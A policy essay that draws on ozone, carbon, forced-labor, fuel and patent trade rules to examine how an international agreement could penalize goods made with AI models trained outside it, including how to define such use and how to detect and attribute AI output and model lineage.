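The tax is associated with smuggling, mostly of the chemicals rather than the goods made with them. Pasfield and Paeffgen report in *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax* that in the mid-1990s ozone-depleting substances were second only to cocaine among the goods smuggled through Miami. The Environmental Protection Agency checked the companies that had permission to import but did not notice those importing without it. Customs officers knew who was importing but had not heard of the restrictions. One Miami inspector learned of them when she had her car's air conditioning repaired, and was alarmed by how much of the chemical was passing through her port.

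A smuggled cylinder was valuable because the phase-out had made its contents scarce and the tax had made legal supplies more expensive. A video recorder cleaned with CFC-113 was worth no more than any other, so its importer could bring it in openly, then submit a false letter or file no tax return. Tax examiners look for such evasion by comparing returns with customs records and brokers' statements. The disputes over letters show that examiners doubted many importers' claims, but not how many were false.

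The United States uses the same approach for a separate tax on imported chemical substances, which Congress revived effective July 2022. Importers who know the proportions of taxable chemicals in a substance use them to calculate the tax. Otherwise they use a rate set by the IRS or, if there is none, pay 10 percent of the substance's value.

### Carbon: a default with a surcharge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the greenhouse gases emitted abroad in making goods for the EU market. A steel beam is the same whether the furnace ran on coal or clean electricity. The mechanism covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Reporting began in October 2023, and the charge applies to goods imported since January 2026. Rooper finds the mechanism rigid and administratively complex compared with the American ozone tax.

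Customs authorities know the type of good, its weight and its country of origin, but not the emissions of the plant that made it. The importer can report the plant's actual emissions, if an accredited verifier has checked them, or use a default value for that product and country. If there are no reliable data for a country, the default is based on the exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne. The rules that the European Commission adopted in December 2025 also add 10 percent to the default for most goods in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028.

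Suppose the default for a tonne of some steel product is two tonnes of carbon dioxide, which the 2026 surcharge raises to 2.2. A mill that emits 1.5 tonnes can hire a verifier and save its customer the charge on the other 0.7, while a mill that emits three will accept the default. A default therefore encourages cleaner producers to report their emissions but protects the worst ones, unless the authority sets it high enough that almost every producer gains by reporting, which is the purpose of the surcharge. The ozone table had no such surcharge, since it assumed that a factory that didn't report was typical.

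Inspectors can verify a steel mill's emissions because those emissions have physical causes. Comparing the coal and electricity a mill bought with the steel it shipped will reveal any large discrepancy. Inspectors need the mill's cooperation, but a mill that refuses is assigned the default emissions value, so its refusal does not stop the system from working.

Some goods legally avoid the charge. A company with one clean mill and one dirty mill can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without changing its total emissions. Under a simplification adopted in October 2025, importers also pay nothing if they bring in no more than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year, not counting hydrogen and electricity. A manufacturer could also avoid the charge by turning steel into a product the mechanism does not cover, such as a washing machine, before exporting it. In December 2025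 the Commission proposed to extend the mechanism from 2028 to about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminum, including machinery and household appliances. Even then, it would reach only a short way down the supply chain, to goods whose metal content customs officers can estimate by looking at them.

### Forced labor: guilty until documented

A cotton shirt doesn't show whether the person who picked the cotton was free to leave. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) does not require American customs officers to find out. According to USTR's *Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force Release of the 2025 Update* (2025), the law has presumed since June 2022 that the United States must refuse any goods produced wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list. Enforcement therefore depends on where the goods were made and by which company, which shipping and purchase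 records may establish, rather than on working conditions, which an importer in California can hardly determine.

The list grew from 144 entries in August 2025 to 190 by the end of October 2026, when the government added three related Chinese genetics companies, BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and BGI Group. Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026) carries the announcement, in which the government accuses the companies of helping the Xinjiang authorities monitor ethnic minorities with genetic data. Customs now presumes that everything these companies produce is inadmissible, so it does not have to connect a particular gene sequencer with a particular worker.

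In June 2026 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) published new guidance for importers, which *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) explains for a law firm's clients. If officers only suspect a link to Xinjiang or a listed company, they may detain the goods, and the importer has 30 days to respond. If they establish the link, they exclude the goods, and the importer can export them, destroy them, or protest within 180 days.

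An importer can argue that the law does not apply because no part of the supply chain runs through Xinjiang or a listed company. Or it can concede the link and try to rebut the presumption with "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody used forced labor, which is much harder. McAllister and colleagues warn that missing documents from a single supplier can defeat the whole request, and that sworn statements, redacted records and untranslated papers are unlikely to satisfy the agency. It wants purchase orders, production records and transport documents for every stage. The IRS had reached roughly the same position by 2007, but here the demand rests on a statute and the penalty is losing the shipment.

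Most shipments that customs stops do not enter the country. The law firm Troutman (2026) reports that customs stopped about 7,325 shipments in the 2025 fiscal year, over 50 percent more than the year before, and eventually released about 6.5 percent of them. The published data do not show whether the importers of the released shipments proved that the law did not apply or overcame the presumption. McAllister and colleagues report that customs detained 17,651 shipments from the start of that fiscal year through April 2026 and denied entry to 10,959, or 62 percent. Electronics made up by far the largest share by value, at about $180 million.

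These totals are not directly comparable. Miller (2026), in *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard*, counted just over 18,000 shipments, worth $3.81 billion, from 2022 to January 2026. CBP now counts each import transaction as a separate shipment (CBP, 2026), which probably explains most of the gap. A low release rate does not prove that the detained goods were made with forced labor, because the rate would also be low if many innocent importers could not assemble the documents in time or decided that a $15,000 shipment was not worth the legal fees.

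The figures leave out goods that customs never stopped. Officers have to suspect a shipment before the presumption has any effect, so tainted cotton has a good chance of getting through if it is spun in one country, sewn in another and documented as coming from a third. Suppliers can also mix it with other cotton. The 2026 guidance advises on isotopic testing, which compares a material's chemical signature with that of the region it supposedly came from and may reveal such mixing. The test can help establish where cotton grew but not who picked it.

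A 2017 American sanctions law presumes that anything produced by North Korean nationals, anywhere in the world, was made with forced labor. Because the law covers North Koreans working in factories in countries that are not under sanctions, it is harder to apply than a rule about a region. Another American rule lets customs hold back a product from a named source on "reasonable suspicion" of forced labor. Customs issued five such orders in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026. It also eased an earlier order on palm oil after deciding that the forced-labor concerns had been dealt with, so a producer who reforms can regain access to the market.

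### Fuel: proof of origin, and countries that need none

Diesel refined from Russian crude is chemically much like any other diesel, and under ordinary customs rules it originates in the country that refined it. After the EU banned most Russian oil, refineries in countries such as India and Turkey could still buy Russian crude and sell the diesel to Europeans. In July 2025 the EU adopted a ban, effective January 21, 2026, on importing petroleum products refined from Russian crude in third countries.

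Here the authority knows which port the tanker left and often which refinery filled it. The importer must show which country the crude came from, or the cargo may not enter. The regulation's original terms exempt a large part of the trade from this duty. Importers need no proof for fuel from Canada, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or the United States, which all restrict Russian oil themselves. The EU also presumes that a country's refineries used domestic crude if the country exported more crude than it imported in the previous year, unless a national authority has reasonable grounds to think otherwise.

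The presumptions concentrate the paperwork on countries that both import crude and export fuel, where the problem is greatest. But they also weaken the rule, because a country that pumps plenty of oil can import cheap Russian crude for its refineries, export its own crude, and still qualify for the presumption. Since a refinery may run Russian and other crude through the same equipment, the Commission's guidance accepts fuel from a separate production line, or from a refinery that has taken in no Russian crude for 60 days. A refiner with two plants can do what the steel company does, and reserve the one that uses no Russian crude for Europe.

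### If the hidden input were an AI model

An exact method for AI would require a letter from every firm that helped design or make a product, stating which models the firm used. Component makers would have to write their own letters, as they eventually did for the IRS, and the design consultants and software suppliers behind them might have to as well. Each firm would also have to show that it had used no other models. A factory that gave up CFCs could produce the invoice for its new cleaning machine, which made it unlikely that the factory still used the old solvent. But a subscription to a member's model does not make it unlikely that an engineer also consulted another model, particularly one that was free to download.

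To set up a table, the authority would have to decide how much AI typically goes into a gearbox or a drug, and in what unit. CFCs were measured in pounds, and scientists could rank them by the harm each pound did, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model's contribution to a design. A percentage of the product's value would avoid this problem and be by far the easiest figure to administer, though it would fall as heavily on a firm that used an outside-trained model once as on a firm that used it for everything. Any table would also need revision far more often than the IRS managed. The IRS's weights for electronics were obsolete within about five years, and industry's use of AI is changing faster than soldering methods did.

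A default with a surcharge, on the European model, would require less of the authority. It could assume that every product from a non-member relied heavily on outside-trained models, charge accordingly, and leave exporters to prove a lower figure. Finding someone to check that proof would be difficult. A carbon verifier can test a mill's account against its fuel bills, but a verifier of AI use would need access to computer logs and design files, which companies guard closely, and would have no meter reading to compare them with. The non-member's government might also forbid the visit. The default would then become a flat tariff on the country's exports, which firms would pay equally whether or not they had avoided outside-trained models.

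The forced-labor approach would start with a list of the developers of outside-trained models and the manufacturers known to use them. Members could then presume that those manufacturers' goods were made with the models. An ordinary government could do this, because companies advertise such partnerships and intelligence agencies can discover others. Presuming the same of a whole country would also be simple, but it would amount to an embargo unless importers had a realistic way to rebut the presumption. A shirt importer can trace cotton back to a field through physical deliveries, but the use of a model may leave no delivery to trace. With open-weight models, customs would be looking for an input that may turn up in any country, as it already does with North Korean labor.

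Country-based presumptions would suit an AI agreement best, at least for trade among its members. Goods from a country with certified oversight could enter without documentation, as Norwegian diesel does, and officials could concentrate on goods from other countries. The exemption would be only as reliable as each member's control over the models its companies use. The 60-day rule would be harder to copy, because a refinery has little Russian crude left in its tanks after two months without a Russian delivery, whereas a company can keep using a downloaded model indefinitely.

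## When does a product count as made with a given AI model?

A producer can attest that it used no outside-trained model only if the rule defines "used", as the US tax on ozone-depleting chemicals did for solvents. For AI, the authority has to decide how closely a model must be linked to a product for the product to count as made with it, and which models count as outside-trained, since people copy, fine-tune and distill existing models.

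One test case is a car built in a non-member country, where an AI model trained outside the agreement wrote much of the car's software and proposed the chemistry of its battery. Engineers tested both. The finished car does not contain the model or connect to it.

### From a subscription to a shirt

The link between a product and a model is closest when the developer sells subscriptions to the model. Member countries could require a license for any such service. That would reduce the developer's direct earnings from the model in those countries, but customers elsewhere could still export whatever they made with it.

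The model also produces text, images and software that people sell separately. A rule could require sellers to declare which model generated a file, whether it is a translated novel, an advertising film or an accounting program. But if a programmer accepts some of a model's suggestions and rewrites others, a year later nobody can separate the model's code from the programmer's, so the rule would have to define how much editing is needed before a product no longer counts as made with the model.

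In services such as auditing or architecture, people do the work with a model's help. Members of the agreement could require foreign firms to promise not to use models trained outside it for clients in member countries. A firm might make that promise honestly and still break it, because its workers may use such models without its knowledge. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed a Census Bureau survey of American businesses and found that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it.

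If a household robot runs the model on board, the robot's software is evidence of that. A rule could require the manufacturer to list the installed models and let inspectors compare the list with the software. The manufacturer could respond by shipping the robot without a model and letting the buyer download one.

When a model helped to design a good, such as a drug, a chip or a car battery, the evidence stays with the company that designed it. Drug regulators already review a long file on each new medicine, so a member could add a question about AI models to that file, but a product such as a gearbox gets no comparable review.

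The link is weakest when a shirt manufacturer uses the model only to plan deliveries or keep its accounts. The shirt would be the same without the model, though it might cost slightly more. Regulators could enforce a rule covering such uses only through a declaration for the whole company, and the rule would apply to everything the company sells.

An AI model can contribute much of a product's value even if it was used long before manufacturing began. Almost all of a drug's value, for example, may come from the choice of molecule, which the model selected years before the factory made any tablets.

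### Where to draw the line

The simplest cut-off is a closed list of products, like the Montreal Protocol's Annex D. Importers could look up their goods in advance, and customs officers could ignore products that aren't on the list. But producers can redesign goods to fall outside a list, and negotiators will leave out products that nobody has invented yet. A car designed with the model would avoid the penalty unless cars were on the list. If they were, the authority would still need a second test to distinguish that car from one that engineers designed without the model.

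The result of a minimum-share-of-value test depends on how the authority measures the model's contribution, although the test looks more precise. Suppose the car sells for $30,000, of which the battery accounts for $8,000 and the software for $2,000, and the penalty applies from 10 percent. Counting the full value of both parts gives 33 percent. If buyers would pay only $900 less for the same car with a conventional battery and software, counting that difference gives 3 percent. The authority could instead count what the manufacturer paid for the model. If the fees came to $3 million and the factory builds 300,000 cars, that is $10 a car, or 0.03 percent, and a manufacturer that downloaded open weights would have paid no fees. The ozone tax's cost threshold for electronic goods is easier to apply, because electronic components come with invoices.

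A third approach penalizes a product only if the model was essential to the result. This comes closest to the purpose of the penalty, because it singles out goods that would not exist without the forbidden training. But it requires guessing what would have happened without the model. The carmaker will argue that its chemists would have found the battery anyway, or that a model trained under the agreement would have found it a month later.

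The test can also cover too much if taken literally. If the model's cash-flow forecasts saved the carmaker from bankruptcy, every car it has built since depends on the model. Lemley (2017) explains in *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* that courts face the same difficulty with accidents. A collision may cause a driver to miss work, the employer to lose a contract, and the shareholders to lose some of their savings, but the law compensates only losses that are direct and foreseeable enough. An AI agreement would need a similar limit, and exporters would litigate over where to draw it.

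The last option is to penalize any use of the model, as in Trager and colleagues' broadest wording. This requires no threshold or guesswork about alternatives. The car would be penalized, but it would also be penalized if one engineer had only used the model to edit an email about the brakes.

### How much trade each test would cover

American surveys of AI use give a rough idea of the difference, because a change of wording has already changed the results. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". According to EIG, the share that said yes rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, but the question left out marketing, accounting and brainstorming. In November 2025 the bureau began asking instead whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions".

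Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share of manufacturers saying they use AI then rose by 159 percent, or 7.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 5 percent to about 12 percent. Part of that increase may be real growth between the surveys. A penalty limited to AI used in production would have covered fewer than half as many manufacturers as one that included their offices. Bonney and colleagues found the same pattern within firms. Businesses that use AI are most likely to use it for sales and marketing, and least likely for distribution, production and sourcing.

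Between 17 and 20 percent of firms across all industries used AI in some function from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But most firms are tiny, and large ones do most of the exporting. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share had reached 40.7 percent by October 2026, according to a calculation in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Allen cites a November 2025 survey of executives, which implies that 78 percent of the American labor force works at firms that have adopted AI.

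Looser definitions produce even higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that this figure comes from the transactions of businesses in the payment company Ramp's sample, and that one payment in a month is enough to count. Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey of respondents in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten of whom said their organizations regularly used AI.

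A test of whether the model was essential would have covered much less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. This is only a rough guide, because a product can depend on AI without any change in its maker's productivity, and models have improved a great deal since the survey.

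These surveys count every kind of AI, including models an agreement would allow, so they set an upper limit on the trade at stake. In a non-member country with its own leading developers, the true figure could be close to that limit. According to Allen, about a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Under an attestation system, those firms would have to find out before they could sign.

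### What patent law does with a hidden process

An American patent has no force abroad, so a foreign factory could once use a patented process freely and ship the products to the United States. Congress closed this gap in 1988 by making the import itself an infringement. Under section 271(g) of the U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent*, anyone who imports, sells or uses in the United States a product made by a process patented there is liable unless the patent's owner has agreed. A product no longer counts as made by the process if later processes have "materially changed" it, or if it has become "a trivial and nonessential component" of another product. Cotropia (2007) told a Senate committee that other countries covered only products made "directly" by the process, and that Congress added the two exceptions instead of adopting that word.

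The leading case on designs is *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003), decided by the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patents. Housey had patented a way to find out whether a substance activates or blocks a given protein. A laboratory applies the substance to two lines of cells, one of which makes more of the protein, and compares the results. Housey accused Bayer of using the method to find a drug, and argued that both the drug and the information about it were products of the patented process.

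The court rejected both arguments without having to decide whether Bayer had used the method. It read "made" as "manufactured", which excludes information. The drug did not count either, because the process must play a direct part in manufacture, not merely serve "to identify the product to be manufactured" (quoted in Barthalow 2005, *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals*).

For the same reason, an AI-designed drug would not count as made with the model. The model supplies information, and the factory makes the tablets from the formula without using the model. The car's battery and software would not count either. A door panel welded by robots that run the model would count, because the model takes a direct part in making it. An AI agreement that copied this rule would therefore penalize the welding, which other robots could do equally well, but not the battery, which may be why people buy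 the car.

| Output of an outside-trained model | On a list of AI services and devices? | Model essential? | "Made by" the model, as in *Bayer*? | Any use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription to the model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software it wrote | If listed | Often | No | Yes |
| Audit by accountants who used it | No | Seldom | No | Yes |
| Household robot that runs it | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |
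| Drug or battery it designed | No | Often | No | Yes |
| Door panel welded by robots running it | No | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Shirt whose maker used it for accounts | No | No | No | Yes |

Barthalow argues that the court was wrong because the discovery is the product and the drug embodies it, and that the ruling encourages companies to do their early research abroad and bring home the results. The same loophole would weaken an output penalty. A drug company in a member country could send its hardest design problems to an office in a non-member country and get back a formula.

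Drafters could avoid this by covering goods "designed or made" with an outside-trained model, but the two exceptions would then matter. Chemists usually modify a promising molecule before it becomes a drug, and a company would call that a material change. An earlier case, *Bio-Technology General v. Genentech* (1996), suggests that the company might lose. The patented process in that case made a plasmid, a small piece of DNA, and bacteria carrying it then produced human growth hormone. The plasmid and the hormone are entirely different materials, but the court held that the process had made the hormone, because Congress had discussed almost exactly this situation when it wrote the law. An AI agreement could also list examples, such as a molecule and its close chemical relatives. The exception for trivial components would exempt the car if the model had written only the code for the seat heaters,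 but probably not if it had written the code for the brakes.

Branches of intellectual property law differ in how they treat products developed through unauthorized use of protected material. Copyright law does not restrict a final product that is not itself a copy, even if its maker copied something along the way. In Lemley's example, a scientist uses a patented microscope without permission and discovers a drug. Patent law will not ban the drug but may allow a royalty based on its sales. In 2012 a jury awarded Monsanto $1 billion because DuPont had used its patented soybeans in research, although DuPont had not yet sold a product. Trade secret law is the strictest, since courts can temporarily ban products developed with a stolen secret even if the products do not contain it.

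That ban usually lasts only as long as the head start the thief gained. An AI agreement could set the same limit. If members' models would have needed two more years to find the same molecule, members would keep the tablet out for two years. Someone would have to estimate the delay, but the penalty on a useful medicine would eventually end.

Lemley proposes that courts weigh the infringer's state of mind, how easily the owner can enforce the right against the infringing products, and how much the final product adds beyond what was infringed. These considerations conflict for an AI-designed drug. Members cannot stop a foreign laboratory from using the model, which favors penalizing the drug. But the drug also took years of chemistry and clinical trials, and a ban would treat all of that work as the model's output.

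### Copies, descendants and older models

Even a perfect test of whether a product was made with a given model fails if nobody can agree on which models were trained outside the agreement. Suppose a developer in a non-member country uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model and publishes the weights. A university in a member country then fine-tunes it with 10^21 FLOP, far below the 10^24 at which Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a license. The new model complies if the authority counts only the university's run, but it exceeds the threshold a hundredfold if the authority also counts the original training.

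For fine-tuned models, the safer rule is to count the training of a model's ancestors along with its own. Otherwise, a company could make any open-weight model compliant by training it for a few more hours in a member country. Distillation is harder to classify because the new model shares no weights with the one it learned from. Ignoring distillation would encourage companies to use it to copy models trained outside the agreement. But if the rule covered every trace of distillation, nearly all new models would violate it, including the members' own, because developers train on web pages and many of those were written by AI models.

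A threshold would limit how many generations of models count as outside-trained. If each model takes 10 percent of its training data from its predecessor's answers, the original model's share is 10 percent in the first generation, 1 percent in the second and 0.1 percent in the third. With a cut-off at 5 percent, only the first generation would count. But the amount of data is a poor measure of what a model has learned from it. A few thousand well-chosen solutions to hard problems may improve a model more than millions of ordinary web pages.

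Members could instead let a model's outside-trained status expire. If the agreement caps the computing power used in training and later raises the cap, a model could lose that status once the cap exceeds the computing power used to train it, provided it also passes the members' safety tests. Models derived from it would be cleared at the same time, so companies would not have to trace a model's lineage back indefinitely.

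Models trained before the agreement raise a different problem, because their developers had no rules to follow. Counting them all as outside-trained would penalize the members' own industries, which will have used such models for years, but exempting them all would lead developers to rush to finish large training runs before the deadline. The 1988 patent law dealt with a similar problem by exempting products that a company was already selling in the United States, or had made substantial preparations to sell, on January 1, 1988. Congress passed the law that August, so nobody could rush a product to market to qualify. An AI agreement could also set its cut-off date before the signing, perhaps on the day negotiations open.

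The patent law exempted only particular products, and only for companies already selling them or preparing to. Under a similar rule, a drug already on the market would be exempt, but a new drug would be subject to the penalty even if its maker had found it with the same old model. Exempting the model itself would be simpler and much more generous, because a company can keep using old weights, and improving them through fine-tuning, indefinitely.

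Whether the car is penalized could depend entirely on these choices. Suppose a fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model trained outside the agreement designed the battery, and a model distilled from a different outside-trained model wrote the software. The battery alone is penalized if only shared weights count, and the software is penalized as well if distillation also counts. If the open-weight model dates from before the cut-off and the agreement exempts older models and their fine-tuned copies, only the software can be grounds for excluding the car.

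## Can anyone tell which model was used?

A customs authority has to know whether the manufacturer used AI, which model it used, and whether the developer trained that model within the agreement's rules before it turns the car away. Proof that AI wrote the car's software does not justify a penalty by itself, because companies in member countries will use AI too. The model's name is not enough either, unless the authority knows how the developer trained it.

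The available evidence depends on the product. Text, images and code can carry traces of the model that produced them. If a model is still running, behind a subscription or inside a robot, an inspector can query it. A car battery carries no such traces and contains no running model, so only the manufacturer's records could connect it to a model.

### Detecting AI in text and images

Some AI tools mark what they produce. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a record to a file. The record lists where the file came from, how people edited it and whether AI was involved, and a digital signature ties it to that file. Leica built the standard into a consumer camera in 2023, and image generators now use it too. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the record is evidence when present, but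 its absence is not evidence either way, because attaching it is optional and ordinary handling often removes it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the record describes a file's history and does not prove that the content is true. Inspectors enforcing an output penalty would need only the history, but they would have to trust whoever signed the record, who may be in a non-member country.

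A watermark is part of the content itself. The generator slightly alters an image's pixels, or slightly favors certain words in a text, and a detector that knows the pattern looks for it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, rates Google's image watermark, SynthID, as more than 99 percent robust to common edits, but the text version as only moderately robust. The text version also needs a long passage. A determined opponent who knows how a generator works can defeat any watermark.

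Marks embedded in AI-generated files do not always identify the model. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) checked sample files from commercial tools. An image from Meta's tool had a label in its metadata but no C2PA record. Images from Gemini, ChatGPT and Runway all had both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark, so the watermark alone would not show which company's model made each one.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring marks. Article 50 of its AI Act obliges providers to mark AI-generated content. The Commission published a code of practice with practical guidance on June 10, 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). According to the law firm Freshfields, providers will generally need at least two layers of machine-readable marking. One layer is enough for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, and for AI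 built into a closed physical product. Another law firm, PLMJ, says the code treats logs kept by the provider as a supplement that suits text better than pictures.

These rules aim to tell a reader or viewer that AI made something. A developer in a non-member country would have little reason to mark its output for foreign customs officers, since its customers would then lose sales. Members could treat unmarked content as suspect, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this works only if everyone attaches provenance data to everything, including what people make without AI.

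Detectors can also recognize AI writing that carries no mark, and have become very good at it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Across 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the texts written entirely by AI, as did Pangram, a commercial detector. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. On newer material, it flagged 0.5 percent of 812 news articles that Pangram attributed to people, though nobody could check who had written them.

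Mixed work is harder to classify. When AI had written up or edited a person's ideas, the best models detected the AI's part only about 80 percent of the time. Some of those edits changed only about 2 percent of the words.

In the opposite mixture, the model supplies the idea and people do the rest, which is closer to the case of the car's battery. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 traced the ideas to AI in 98 percent of these stories, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 64 percent and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30 percent. Even the best result depended on having a full story to read, with its plot and themes, and an inspector would have much less evidence to examine in a battery.

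### Naming the model

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier could identify which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1 percent of the time. Such figures depend heavily on the test. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), Ko, Lee and colleagues trained a system on texts from an old version of each of five model families. It named the right family for 99.7 percent of new texts of the same kind, but for only 74.3 percent of 21,615 texts that covered unfamiliar subjects and came from newer versions. Most of the drop came from the newer versions, which is a problem for customs because developers release new versions every few months.

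Identifying a model's family is much easier than identifying the individual model. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports 80.4 percent accuracy for the family and 49.6 percent for the individual model from a single output. For computer code, *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites a classifier that was more than 95 percent accurate when choosing among only five models. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test for detectors of AI-written code, tests only whether they can identify the family, on the grounds that naming individual models becomes impractical as their number grows.

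Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models by 11 developers and asked other models who had written them, without supplying a list of candidates. Fable 5.2 named the right company for almost every text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but for only 35 percent of texts from the other eight developers. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The three best detectors attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. If China were outside the agreement and the United States inside, an inspector who relied on these detectors would admit most of Kimi K3's texts as Claude's.

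An inspector who can question the model directly has a better chance. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models simple questions such as "Name a smell", allowing one word per answer and repeating each question eight times. Each model's profile is a count of its answers. To identify an unknown model, the inspector asks it the same questions and finds the profile under which the model's answers are most likely.

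The estimated probability that a profiled model gives a particular answer is (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V), where n is how often the model gave that answer, N is how many of its answers to the question are on record, and V is one more than the number of different answers from all the models combined. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" in six of eight runs, another in none of eight, and V is 20. The estimates are 6.1/10 = 0.61 and 0.1/10 = 0.01, so a single "petrichor" makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second. The inspector multiplies each model's estimates across all the questions. With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method picked the exact model 92.5 percent of the time.

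The way a company runs a model affects how well it can be identified. Even a bland standing instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant", reduced the performance of Parikh's method by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a made-up persona reduced it by up to 16. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, can alter the answers as much as switching to a different model. The study therefore recorded 115 models at several settings each. Looking for the closest match identified the right model 81 percent of the time, and a trained classifier did so 90 percent of the time.

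Checking a claim about which model was used is a different task from identifying an unknown model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tested such claims by comparing one-word answers from 165 models. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3 percent of true claims and accepted 7.3 percent of false ones. When Bruckner used the same kind of answers to guess a model's family, only 59.5 percent of the guesses were right.

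Parikh's method can only choose among models that have already been profiled. It identifies an unprofiled model as its nearest profiled relative, and Parikh has not tested a way for it to indicate that none of them match. A developer in a non-member country could keep its best model for domestic companies, and inspectors abroad would then have no chance to profile it.

### Physical goods

No test of the car's battery can identify which model was used, because the battery, like the drug tablet, contains no trace of the model. An engineer might suspect that software had designed an oddly shaped bracket, but older design software also produces odd shapes, and the shape would not show which model was used.

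The design office may still have transcripts, drafts and code, and an inspector with access to them could use the methods already described.

### Copies and distilled models

Even if an inspector finds the model, it may have a new name. The inspector can compare its weights with those of a possible ancestor if both sets are available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether two models were trained independently. The test simulates many other sets of weights that would have been equally likely if they were, and checks whether the real pair is more alike than the simulated ones. The test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

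Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare models' weights after removing the patterns that training produces in any model of the same type. On benchmarks built from small models, their score separated every modified copy from every independently trained model, and it also separated the copies from distilled models. In a case study of public Llama 2 models, the score correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated.

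These tests require the two models to have compatible designs and the inspector to have both files. If the suspected ancestor is an open-weight model, anyone can download it. A company that sells a descendant through an API would have to give the inspector the descendant's file.

Tests that work without the weights are less dependable. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to identify related models from billing data, which reveal how a model divides text into tokens, the short pieces it processes. The method was perfect in development, but on new examples it could judge only half of the pairs, and among those it recognized only half of the related ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests with exact error rates, but running them requires at least part of the original developer's training data. A developer outside the agreement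 is unlikely to supply that data to help members penalize its customers.

Distillation can only be inferred from behavior. A model usually predicts text it was trained on better than other text, so one approach is to check whether the suspect model predicts the teacher's answers unusually well. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) builds on this approach. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) determined what counts as unusual by training two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and one only on reference answers. Their test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which means it would also wrongly flag about one in fifty independent models. They tried it on only one small teacher. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) doesn't need the teacher's weights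 or training data, but it does need the student's weights.

Ko and colleagues tested six public models whose teachers were known: GPT for two, Claude for two and Gemini for two. Their system picked the right teacher for all six, attributing between 63 and 94 percent of each student's texts to it. Among models whose developers had reported no teacher, the system attributed 85 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Claude. However, it could choose only GPT, Claude, Gemini or none of them. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 could name any developer, and it attributed 77 percent of Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot. Both results can be right, since a model may resemble Claude more than GPT or Gemini and still have a recognizable style of its own. The resemblance would justify questioning Moonshot, but a penalty would need better proof.

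### What company records can show

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can log every request along with the customer's account. In principle, an investigator could match a battery design to the conversation that produced it. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) considers using such logs to trace misuse, but objects that they raise privacy concerns, require cooperation from companies in other jurisdictions, and fail when people run open-source tools on their own machines. Under an output penalty, investigators would be requesting logs from a company whose government has refused to join the agreement, and which would lose business by providing them.

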